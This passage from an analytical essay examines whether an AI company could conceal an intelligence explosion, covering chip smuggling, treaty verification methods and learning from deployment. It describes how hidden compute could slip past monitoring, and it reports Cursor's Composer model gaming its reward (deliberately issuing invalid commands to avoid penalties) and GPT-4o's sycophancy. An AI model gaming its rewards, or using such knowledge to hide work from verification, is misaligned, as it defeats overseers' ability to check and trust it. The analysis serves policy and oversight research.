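The researchers combined the two models by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the diversion cases. This also narrowed the range, which would be fully justified only if the errors in the two methods were independent. They probably aren't, because some of the same chips are likely to appear in both sets of evidence.

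The estimate from ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, extends an earlier model from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. That model also inspired Epoch AI's resale calculation. Both use newer data, but the shared model makes ChinaTalk's estimate weaker confirmation of Epoch AI's than an independent estimate would be. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, though the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The estimates disagree most about which chips were smuggled in 2025. Epoch AI thinks about half were Blackwells, which each count for more H100e than older chips.

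Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025, but only about 3% of the world's. At the top of its range, they made up more than half of China's. In either case, a rival that counted only China's legal imports and domestic production would have badly underestimated the country's computing power. The study leaves out the computing power that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, which US rules generally allow.

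C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that uses public records to trace illicit trade, later found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. It also found 50 shipments in trade data, together worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. At Nvidia's average price of about $25,000 per Hopper chip, that would be around 500 chips.

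These numbers are tiny compared with 660,000. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the available documents, and says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. The findings confirm that smuggling routes exist and that some buyers have official connections, but they don't help much in choosing between 290,000 and 1.6 million. C4ADS also examined Megaspeed and found a complicated set of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. The company's $4.6 billion of Nvidia imports is much larger than the other two figures, but it covers all of the company's Nvidia imports, including chips that Nvidia later found where they were supposed to be.

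### Many small buyers or one large cluster

None of this shows that anyone has gathered smuggled chips into one secret cluster. Most of the orders reporters described were small. One seller told The New York Times that companies bought 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another mentioned a single order of 2,000. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which also suggests a market with many buyers and sellers. A frontier training cluster needs its chips in one building or a few, with fast connections between them, so a university with a few dozen chips can't contribute much.

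Larger orders can attract attention. In one case listed by Epoch AI, a broker arranged the sale of servers with 2,400 chips, worth $120 million, to a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was big enough to trigger a compulsory inspection by Nvidia staff, but it would have supplied only about 2% of a 100,000 H100e cluster.

A site with all 660,000 H100e would need between 560 and 920 MW of IT power, depending on whether its chips were as efficient as those in Colossus 2 or the older ones in Colossus 1. It would be among the largest AI data centres in the world. Buying the chips secretly would not hide the building, because its builders would still have to clear land and install cooling, as they would for any other data centre.

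However, the evidence that buyers are scattered is incomplete, because Epoch AI's resale figures come from sellers and brokers and don't identify who ended up with the chips. The Supermicro case alone, if all the hardware arrived, would have supplied more computing power than Colossus 1 had in 2024, and a project that collected 15% of the median total would have 100,000 H100e. A government could do that much more easily than a university or a start-up. The smuggling figures are therefore consistent with a hidden cluster large enough to have mattered two years ago, but they aren't evidence that one exists. Estimates of how much a determined state could divert depend more on forecasts than on these records.

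### Following the chips instead of searching for buildings

A government that wants to be sure a rival has no secret cluster can search for the building or track the chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track the chips. They were both working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, but their report gives only their own views.

Their first argument is that dangerous sites may be too small to find. If a developer can spread training over several sites, the size of any one site becomes a weaker clue. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100 chips need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little for electricity use to help much in a search. Chips are also becoming more efficient, and by the estimate they cite, the work done per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. A search for smaller sites must also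 cover many more candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

A search for buildings would also cover many that have nothing to do with AI. When Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, more than 80% of data centres' electricity went to other kinds of computing. Some of those buildings house classified government networks, and few states would let foreign inspectors into them. Any inspectors who got in would still end up looking for AI chips.

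Chips are easier to follow from the start because they come from very few places. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that matter. Koopmanschap and Barten note that three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. An inspector who records each chip at the factory and follows it to a declared site doesn't have to find it later. Scher and colleagues (2025) argue in a more recent draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that sales records would give some assurance even against secret state projects, because classified programmes will probably also have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

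That argument is stronger for a project that buys from Nvidia than for one supplied by a factory in its own country. In the second case, the government under suspicion also controls the sales records, and other states would need their own inspectors in the factory. The smuggling cases show another weakness. Supermicro and Megaspeed were large companies with traceable purchases, but tracking still failed after the sale. CNAS proposed that American exporters be required to report each transfer of a controlled chip, and that chips carry software that lets their owners prove the chips aren't in China. Enforcement was poorly funded at the time. CNAS estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while the US enforcement budget was $55 million a year.

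Tracking works best for chips that nobody has made yet. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat existing chips as a separate problem. When a treaty begins, states would have to declare the chips they already own, and inspectors would have to search for undeclared ones. They conclude that this search is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the amount of compute needed for dangerous AI falls. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that growth continued and every new chip were tracked, the missing chips would soon be a small share of total computing power, but better algorithms could let their owner do more with them.

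Scher and Thiergart recommend watching construction as well as chips, since each method can catch what the other misses. Neither method would reveal what an AI company is secretly doing with chips that it bought openly and installed at a well-known address.

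## Can outsiders tell what a known data centre is running?

As calebp pointed out, a data centre that serves customers looks much like one that runs AI agents for its own developer. The same chips can also train a new model, with no clear sign of this from outside. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to help determine whether a site is operating, but the heat could come from any of these uses.

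A data centre's workload can also change without any change to the building. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic told investors that it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". The same chips could therefore serve customers one week and run experiments the next. The company doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers.

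Outsiders often don't even know which company is using a data centre, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips from cloud companies and the arrangement for any given site is often secret. For example, Amazon has a data centre in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (Epoch AI, 2026) says that at least one industry analyst assigns the site to Anthropic. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic is probably the only user, but isn't sure.

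Anyone who wants to know what a company is doing with its chips therefore has to study the company as a whole.

### Subtracting what the public uses

In *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, calebp wonders whether someone might "crunch the numbers" and notice that a company has far more inference compute than its public models could need. The calculation would be:

Remainder = total compute − compute used to serve the public

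A large remainder would mean the company is using a lot of compute internally. That could include AI systems doing research, but also ordinary training runs and experiments.

Total compute is the easier number to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
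| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million H100e | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million H100e | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million H100e | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its capacity over time in units of power, reporting 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the figure most likely refers to IT power, and that the chips OpenAI added each year match the mix Nvidia had sold about a quarter earlier. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, $16.3 billion in 2025, gives 1.64 million H100e, which is close to the estimate based on power.

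The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The figure of 1.4 gigawatts is a competitor's estimate, from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors. It would give Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42% of OpenAI's. The mismatch may be because Anthropic used cheaper chips or added most of its capacity late in the year. Google DeepMind's capacity is even harder to estimate, because Google divides its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and businesses such as advertising. The gap between the low and high estimates for DeepMind is larger than Anthropic's entire estimated fleet.

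Analysts also have to decide whose compute to count. Microsoft uses some of its chips to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft customers, and OpenAI may not be able to move those chips to research. Including them could add up to about 25% to OpenAI's total.

### Anthropic's accounts as a test

Most companies don't publish what they spend on serving the public, but Anthropic had to give some figures because it was preparing to sell shares. Tom's Hardware used them to break down the company's compute bill, and the rows marked as estimates are the outlet's own.

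| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access (estimate, at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The remainder in 2026 was therefore at least 66% of the bill. Converting that share into chips also requires assuming that a dollar buys the same amount of compute for every purpose and that Anthropic's fleet was still the size Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025. On those assumptions, about 400,000 H100e served the public and 790,000 did everything else.

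Both assumptions are shaky. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2026. The third quarter alone must have cost about $9.9 billion, more than the first half, so its chip fleet was probably growing fast. Anthropic also spent $5 billion on short-term capacity, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts, so its spending is an imperfect guide to how many chips it has.

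Even if the figure of 790,000 is right, it isn't evidence of anything secret, because a large remainder is normal for a company at the frontier. Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that developers use most of their research compute before the final run begins, to try out ideas at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release.

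Press reports collected by Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training, $1 billion for research and $1.8 billion for inference, which leaves a remainder of 69% after inference. AI systems were doing little of the research at that time. By May 2026 they were writing more than 80% of Anthropic's approved code, yet Anthropic's remainder for that half-year was about the same. The match could be a coincidence, because these are different companies and the $1 billion for research was a cost spread over several years. But it illustrates that the remainder need not change if AI systems take over research from people and use the same chips, which is a basic weakness of the method.

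### Why the remainder is so uncertain

An analyst without such accounts would have to estimate serving compute another way, most obviously from revenue, but that can be badly misleading. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic earned $1.14 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. An analyst who applied that ratio to its revenue a year later would have estimated serving costs of $14.3 billion. Since the whole compute bill was only $8.95 billion, the analyst would have concluded that nothing was left for research. In fact, Anthropic was by then earning $6.84 per serving dollar, and about two-thirds of its compute was going to uses other than serving.

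Another approach is to estimate the compute that public models use by multiplying the number of tasks they do by the compute needed per task. Developers rarely publish either number. Compute per task depends on the model's size and efficiency, and both can change quickly. Anthropic says that its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. By that measure, an analyst using a year-old ratio of agents to computing capacity would be wrong by a factor of 1.8.

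The choice of model matters even more. A report listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. With efficient open models, it could run billions.

The table below assumes that an outsider's estimate of Anthropic's serving compute could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. It uses Epoch AI's range for the company's total compute and the rough figure of 400,000 H100e for serving.

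| Compute needed to serve the public | Remainder if total is 842,000 H100e | Remainder if total is 1.19 million | Remainder if total is 1.717 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 H100e | 640,000 | 990,000 | 1,520,000 |
| 400,000 H100e | 440,000 | 790,000 | 1,320,000 |
| 800,000 H100e | 40,000 | 390,000 | 920,000 |

The values in the corners of the table are unlikely, since each requires two large errors at once. But the middle column alone ranges from 390,000 to 990,000 H100e, so a secret programme with several hundred thousand H100e would fit within that uncertainty.

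calebp expects the uncertainty to get worse during a secret intelligence explosion. The company would presumably be good enough at AI by then to offer small, cheap models that compete with the best public ones. It could serve its customers with a fraction of its inference compute and give the rest to the hidden work. The public would see normal products and have no way of knowing how few chips they needed. If Anthropic halved the compute needed for the same service, for instance, it would free about 200,000 H100e, twice the size of Colossus 1 in September 2024.

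However, customers might use all of that capacity. Anthropic says demand for its models has consistently exceeded its available compute. If that remained true, moving chips to internal research would mean turning away paying customers, who were very profitable to serve in 2026. A listed company would also have to record the change, so research would make up a larger share of its published compute costs. An attentive investor might notice, but only months later, and the company could truthfully say it was spending more on research.

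### Checking a company's own account

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper from July 2025, describes a system in which inspectors would require a company to declare what it does with its chips and then check the declaration, rather than guess. Baker and colleagues had international treaties in mind, but they think verification would also help domestic regulators. They consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

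They divide the task into three main parts:

- Declared uses. Did the company really train the model it says it trained, with the data and code it says it used, and does the model comply with the rules?
- Undeclared uses of known sites. Do the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did?
- Undeclared sites. Does the company or state have other large clusters that the inspectors don't know about?

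A cheat needs only one gap, so the system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. The middle question matters most for a secret intelligence explosion in a well-known data centre, because a company could honestly declare all its public models and leave out the AI systems doing research alongside them.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. If fully developed, each would cover all three parts of the task, so one layer could catch what another missed.

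| Layer | What inspectors could observe | Readiness in 2025 | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code, data and models that the chips used | Basic versions existed, but were probably hackable | Operator and chipmakers, perhaps including new chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Needed more research and testing | Operator, to install taps and declare its work |
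| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Needed more research and testing | Operator, to install sensors and declare its work |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know and choose to report | Could start relatively soon | A way for staff to report safely |
| Interviews | What staff say, and whether their accounts agree | Could start relatively soon | Access to staff |
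| National intelligence | Information from human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | Already in use for other purposes | Possibly none |

Chips with two security features could sign a record of each job, confirming which model produced an output or which data went into a training run. This would give inspectors the clearest view, because they wouldn't have to infer the work from outside the chip. The first feature, secure boot, prevents a chip from starting with unapproved system software. The second, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data without showing each other the data.

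Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing. The UK AI Security Institute has tried using some of this technology to run safety tests without exposing confidential information, in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on private data analysis. The pilot tested a declared model, which is much easier than proving that no other model is running.

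Such features have a poor security record. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies in 2024. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices would avoid some of these problems because inspectors could add them to existing clusters. Network taps would record a random sample of the data moving between chips, and inspectors would compare it with what the declared job should have produced. Analogue sensors would measure power use. If a company had hidden extra work, its declared jobs might look unusually slow, or the chips might use more power than those jobs required. A trusted cluster could also repeat random parts of a declared training run to check whether the results matched.

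The sensors would allow much the same subtraction that outsiders now attempt with public figures, but using measurements from inside the building and a detailed list of jobs. The result would still have a margin of error, and Baker and colleagues warn that small deployments could go undetected within it.

### A network tap designed in 2026

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) develops one of these ideas in detail. A device between the cluster and the outside world would compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all data going in or out. Inspectors would receive only the hashes. They could later pick some and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, which would check that the data matched the hashes and fitted the declared work.

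Neither side would have to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters would copy the light in the cables, so the operator could confirm that the inspectors were getting only hashes. The device would also rewrite unused parts of each data packet and change the packet's timing, because an operator could otherwise use these to smuggle information past the inspectors. Both sides would contribute to any random numbers this required, so that neither could control the result.

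Cankaya and colleagues published a design but reported no test of a working device. They estimate that a demonstration model would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus relatively cheap parts. Their calculations focus on clusters that serve language models to outside customers, and they assume that someone is watching the building for secret connections that bypass the tap.

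The design is meant to stop an operator from secretly taking out the results of undeclared work, but it doesn't directly prevent the work itself. AIs doing research inside a cluster might train their own successor there and let it continue the research, with little data leaving the site in the meantime. Taps between the chips would be better suited to catching this, and Cankaya and colleagues plan to describe those separately.

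### What outsiders can infer today

Without the operator's consent, analysts can often tell that a site is running, roughly how much compute it has and who owns it, and sometimes who the tenant is. Adding up a company's sites and contracts gives an upper limit on the computing it could have done, but for the leading developers that limit is very high. The low end of Epoch AI's range for Anthropic is 842,000 H100e, which at 40% utilisation could complete about 42 training runs of Grok 4's size in a year.

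The subtraction works best for an operator with no customers. If analysts find a cluster of 500,000 H100e owned by a state or a company with nothing to sell, they don't need to estimate how much of it serves the public. They still have to work out whether it is training AI, running military software or standing partly idle. OpenAI is at the other extreme, because its roughly one billion users give it an obvious reason to run enormous numbers of chips.

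Looking only at the leading developers would also miss much of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the top five together probably used less than half of it at the end of 2025. Much of the rest belongs to cloud companies with many customers, and an outsider would have to estimate each customer's needs.

An analyst cannot tell from any of these public figures whether people or AI systems are directing the research. METR could investigate this at Anthropic in 2026 because the company gave it access. Of the six layers, only national intelligence might provide an answer without the consent of the company or its government, although an employee could also speak without permission.

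## Would a self-improving system need millions of users to learn from?

A company that could improve its best model only by letting the public use it would have little chance of hiding the improvement. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists this among its objections to secrecy. In full, the argument runs:

1. The strongest AI systems will improve mainly by learning from real use, as people learn at work.
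2. Only millions of users can supply enough different situations to learn from.
3. A developer that wants the strongest system must therefore give the public its newest model.
4. People who use that model will see it improve.
5. A developer therefore can't go through an intelligence explosion in secret.

calebp's post gives the objection a single sentence. Selling weaker models, as calebp suggests, would solve a problem of money but leave the problem of learning open.

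The idea that models need to learn from use owes much to Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who argued that language models lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving at a job through experience. Models can leave notes for later sessions, but he compared this to teaching the saxophone by passing written advice along a queue of beginners who each get one attempt. He thought that solving this problem might lead to a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which copies of one model would work throughout the economy, learn different jobs and pool what they had learned. That could produce something like superintelligence even if nobody found a better algorithm.

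In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed applies a similar idea to secrecy. He doesn't believe the common expectation that progress could happen almost entirely inside data centres and surprise the rest of the world. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. He thinks an isolated AI that improved itself against test scores would get better at tests and not at much else.

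Reed argues that most skills require practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most of them. Learning more from each example wouldn't fix this, because many tasks have no usable examples. People have written a lot about how to negotiate or run a company, but have left few step-by-step records of doing it. Reed also doubts that simulations would help, because an AI can't build a good test of a skill it doesn't understand, and because some information, such as what customers will prefer, doesn't exist until real people make choices.

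Neither writer accepts the whole argument. Reed makes an exception for coding, and Patel doubts that the millionth copy at work would learn much that the others had missed.

### How a model learns from its users

In online learning, a developer updates a model continually from the interactions it is having, so that use and training are one process. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, comes close to this with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the method (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward). Tab handled over 400 million requests a day at the time. Each round of training has five steps:

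1. The current model looks at the code and either suggests an edit or suggests nothing.
2. The programmer accepts or rejects the suggestion.
3. Cursor converts that reaction into a number, the reward.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that actions with a high reward become more likely and actions with a low reward less likely.
5. Cursor gives the new version to users and starts again.

Suppose Cursor wants Tab to make a suggestion only if it has at least a 25% chance of being right for the programmer. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and making no suggestion earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is:

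0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

At a 40% chance the average reward is 0.15, so the model learns to make the suggestion, but at 10% it is −0.15 and the model learns not to. The real reward also depends on things like the suggestion's length.

Step 4 relies on a standard result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a)]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, J for the average reward, π for the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, and R for the reward it then gets. To decide how to change the weights, Cursor works out which change would make each action more likely, multiplies that change by the reward, and averages the results. This average, E, has to cover actions that the current model takes, but as soon as training changes the weights, the existing records come from a different model.

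Researchers call feedback on the current model's own actions "on-policy" and data from other models "off-policy." Suppose an old model only ever finished a line of code, and a new one offers to rewrite whole functions. The old logs contain almost no reactions to such offers, so engineers can't use them to tell whether programmers would welcome the rewrites. They can partly correct for this by giving more weight to old actions that the new model would take more often than the old one did, but the correction becomes less reliable the more the two models differ. Cursor's solution was to update quickly, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to put a new version in front of users and collect the data for the next update.

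### Old records and new models

Off-policy data are far from useless. A language model gets most of its basic knowledge by predicting text that people wrote, which contains no actions of its own. For secrecy, it matters both whose actions the developer learns from and who judges them:

| | Actions of the newest model (on-policy) | Actions of older models or people (off-policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback from outside | Users react to the newest model, so they need access to it | Users react to an older product, and the newest model can stay inside |
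| Feedback from inside | Automatic checks, simulations or staff judge the newest model | The developer reuses its own stored records |

A developer has to release its newest model only if it needs feedback from outside the company on that model's own outputs. If logs from an older product are good enough, the company can offer the public that product and train the successor in-house.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, passes on a suggestion from the researcher Beren Millidge that specialised agents might do jobs and bring what they learn back to a central model, which would absorb it in batches. The agents would not need to be as capable as the central model. So even in Patel's picture of the future, customers might never use the strongest system, although their work kept improving it.

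But old records would become less useful as the hidden model pulled ahead of the public one. If the public model usually gets stuck an hour into a week-long project, its logs contain very little about what goes wrong on the fourth day. A developer could probably use such data to keep its hidden model some way ahead of its public one, but nobody knows how far.

### What live feedback has achieved

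Three documented cases show what developers have got out of their users' reactions so far.

| | Cursor Tab | Cursor Composer 1.5 | OpenAI's GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025 | March 2026 | May 2025 |
| Feedback | Programmers accept or reject suggestions | Programmers' responses to the model's work | Thumbs up or thumbs down |
| Pace | New version in 1.5 to 2 hours | New version in about 5 hours | Five major updates in about a year |
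| Result | 21% fewer suggestions, 28% higher acceptance rate | 2.28% more edits kept, 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies | OpenAI began withdrawing it after four days |

Tab made 79% as many suggestions as before, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If programmers worked as much as before, they accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is a real improvement for users. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) calls Tab the first successful case of improving a live product with online reinforcement learning.

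*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer, which takes on larger programming jobs. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from users' sessions, calculates an update, tests whether the new version has got worse at anything, and releases it if the results are good. Cursor uses live sessions mainly because programmers are hard to simulate. Engineers can build a convincing copy of a programmer's computer, but a simulated programmer introduces errors.

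Composer also found ways to cheat. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by deliberately issuing one when it was likely to fail a task. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with than a simulation does. That may be true, but both cheats worked until the engineers changed the reward.

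None of this has put Cursor far ahead of other developers. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a later model, Composer 2.5, outperformed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 when those were set to lower levels of reasoning. It also cost $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting. But Jain noted in 2025 that most other developers trained on fixed data sets or paid people to rate answers, and released a new model only every few months. Those methods were evidently enough to reach the frontier.

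The GPT-4o case is harder to classify. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models by having them write responses, scoring these on several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. In April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on ratings from ChatGPT users. It doesn't give the details, but most of those ratings were presumably of answers from earlier versions. If so, the new model was trained inside the company on its own responses, which were scored partly using old user feedback, and nobody outside needed to use the new model for this training.

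The update made ChatGPT flatter people, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. The usual tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some of OpenAI's testers felt something was slightly off.

This partly supports the case for learning from deployment, because two days of mass use exposed a fault that the internal checks had missed. But user feedback had probably helped cause the fault. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had paid too much attention to short-term reactions. People can judge whether an answer pleases them much more easily than whether it is correct, so thumbs-up ratings from a million users would be a poor guide to designing a better training algorithm, for example.

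### Learning without customers

Developers have several substitutes for users. They can set tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematical proofs or programs that have to pass a test. They can also build simulated workplaces. Patel describes a supply chain of companies that make practice environments for browsing the web or building financial models in Excel. Developers can also use their models in their own research.

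Simulations are slow to build and imperfect. Reed cites the company Mechanize, which says one engineer spends about a week on each environment to correct a single weakness seen in a leading model. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer 2, says models sometimes notice that an environment is fake and try tricks there to earn more reward. A developer that relied only on simulations might therefore get a worse model than its scores suggested. Reed makes the same complaint about tests in general.

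Mathematics has gone much better. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an unreleased internal model, in 722 manuscripts grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute on average. OpenAI had expanded these evaluations because the model had reached the top of its existing mathematics benchmarks. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, OpenAI said in September that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems in less than a month of training.

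The Free Press Journal notes that nobody had independently verified the claims at the time. OpenAI supplied many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, but warned that some of the others could contain errors. The 4,000 problems yielded 372 families, so most attempts probably led to nothing publishable. Even if much of the collection turned out to be wrong, the rest would show that a model can reach the research frontier in mathematics before any customer has used it.

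The manuscripts don't show that OpenAI could have done this without ever having had users. ChatGPT has a vast number of them, and records of their sessions may have helped train this model or its predecessors. But a company can train on records it already has without releasing anything. A bigger limitation is that mathematics is an unusually favourable subject, because Lean can check whether a proof is valid without human judgment.

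Anthropic's use of its own models is less tidy and closer to ordinary work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. That is about 5 million agent-hours a week, as many hours as 126,000 people would work in 40-hour weeks. Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion decisions by agents that month, or at least 32 million a day. Tab handled about twelve times as many requests a day, but most were guesses about the next few keystrokes, while Anthropic's agents worked on longer jobs whose results the staff could check.

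The company has not said how much of this activity it uses for training, so the 5 million agent-hours are only potential practice. They are also less varied than you might expect from that number, since the agents worked for one company on related problems. Anthropic said its models were not fully autonomous in any area of research it had measured, so its staff were still supplying corrections. In the terms of the table above, this is on-policy feedback from inside, available in very large quantities without any customer having to see the model.

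### Does AI research itself need outside users?

AI research is well suited to internal feedback because the developer owns the models and chips and runs the experiments. If a new training method reaches the same score with half the compute, the developer can measure that without data from customers.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment of this sort that Anthropic published in April 2026. Nine copies of Claude worked in parallel on an open problem in AI safety, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings in a common forum. In a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, they closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The comparison favors the agents somewhat, because they spent around ten times as many hours as two people would in a normal working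 week. The task also had a clear score, and much of a researcher's skill lies in choosing problems that don't have one yet.

AI systems have also become good at reproducing other people's research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce the results of a published paper using its code and data. Here too, the answers can be checked without outside users. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

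In two replies to Patel's June 2025 essay, AI speeds up AI research before it can learn on the job like a person. One reply came from someone who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes an intelligence explosion. He or she gave a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job this way by the end of 2028, compared with Patel's 2032, and attributed nearly all of the difference to AI research. Once AI could code better than any person, it would speed up the search for better algorithms, and a method of flexible online learning that might otherwise have arrived in 2032 would arrive in the same year that AI reached that level of coding.

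The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly expected full automation of AI research before AI matched the best humans at learning from few examples. He estimated that a human brain does about 3×10²³ operations in a lifetime, while the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷. A model that learned as efficiently as a person could fit more than 3,000 lifetimes of learning into one run. Since that would immediately produce a vastly superhuman system, he thought developers would more likely get there in stages, using inefficient learners with a lot of compute and many practice environments.

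Patel finds this order of events very implausible. In his December 2025 essay, he asks how an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn could discover how humans learn, a problem people have been trying to solve for most of a century. He also thinks the companies' behaviour shows that they don't really expect an automated researcher to solve it soon, because if they did, they wouldn't be paying to teach their models how to make PowerPoint slides.

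That second point is weak, because the companies need something to sell in the meantime. The first is stronger, but Patel made it before the 2026 results. A system that solves open problems in mathematics can evidently discover things without learning the way a child does. It is less clear whether it could discover a new way of learning, because progress on learning methods is harder to measure than the validity of a proof.

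Reed argues that the automated researchers would need a wide range of real problems to tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one, and that an isolated data centre doesn't have them. But he concedes that coding and some marketing, communications and legal work are exceptions, because a company like Anthropic can be its own customer there. This concession matters a lot for secrecy because the software feedback loop runs mainly on coding and experiments, so it could go a long way before a shortage of other problems held it back.

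### Abilities beyond research

Reed's case is much stronger for work that depends on other people or on the physical world. He suspects that no AI company has data that would show which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. He doubts that even a much later model could design a better drone from start to finish without advice from someone at the front and without seeing the first prototypes crash.

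Patel gives a similar example. A biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and nobody will build a new training programme for every such task. A useful assistant would have to learn the task on the job, as a new employee does.

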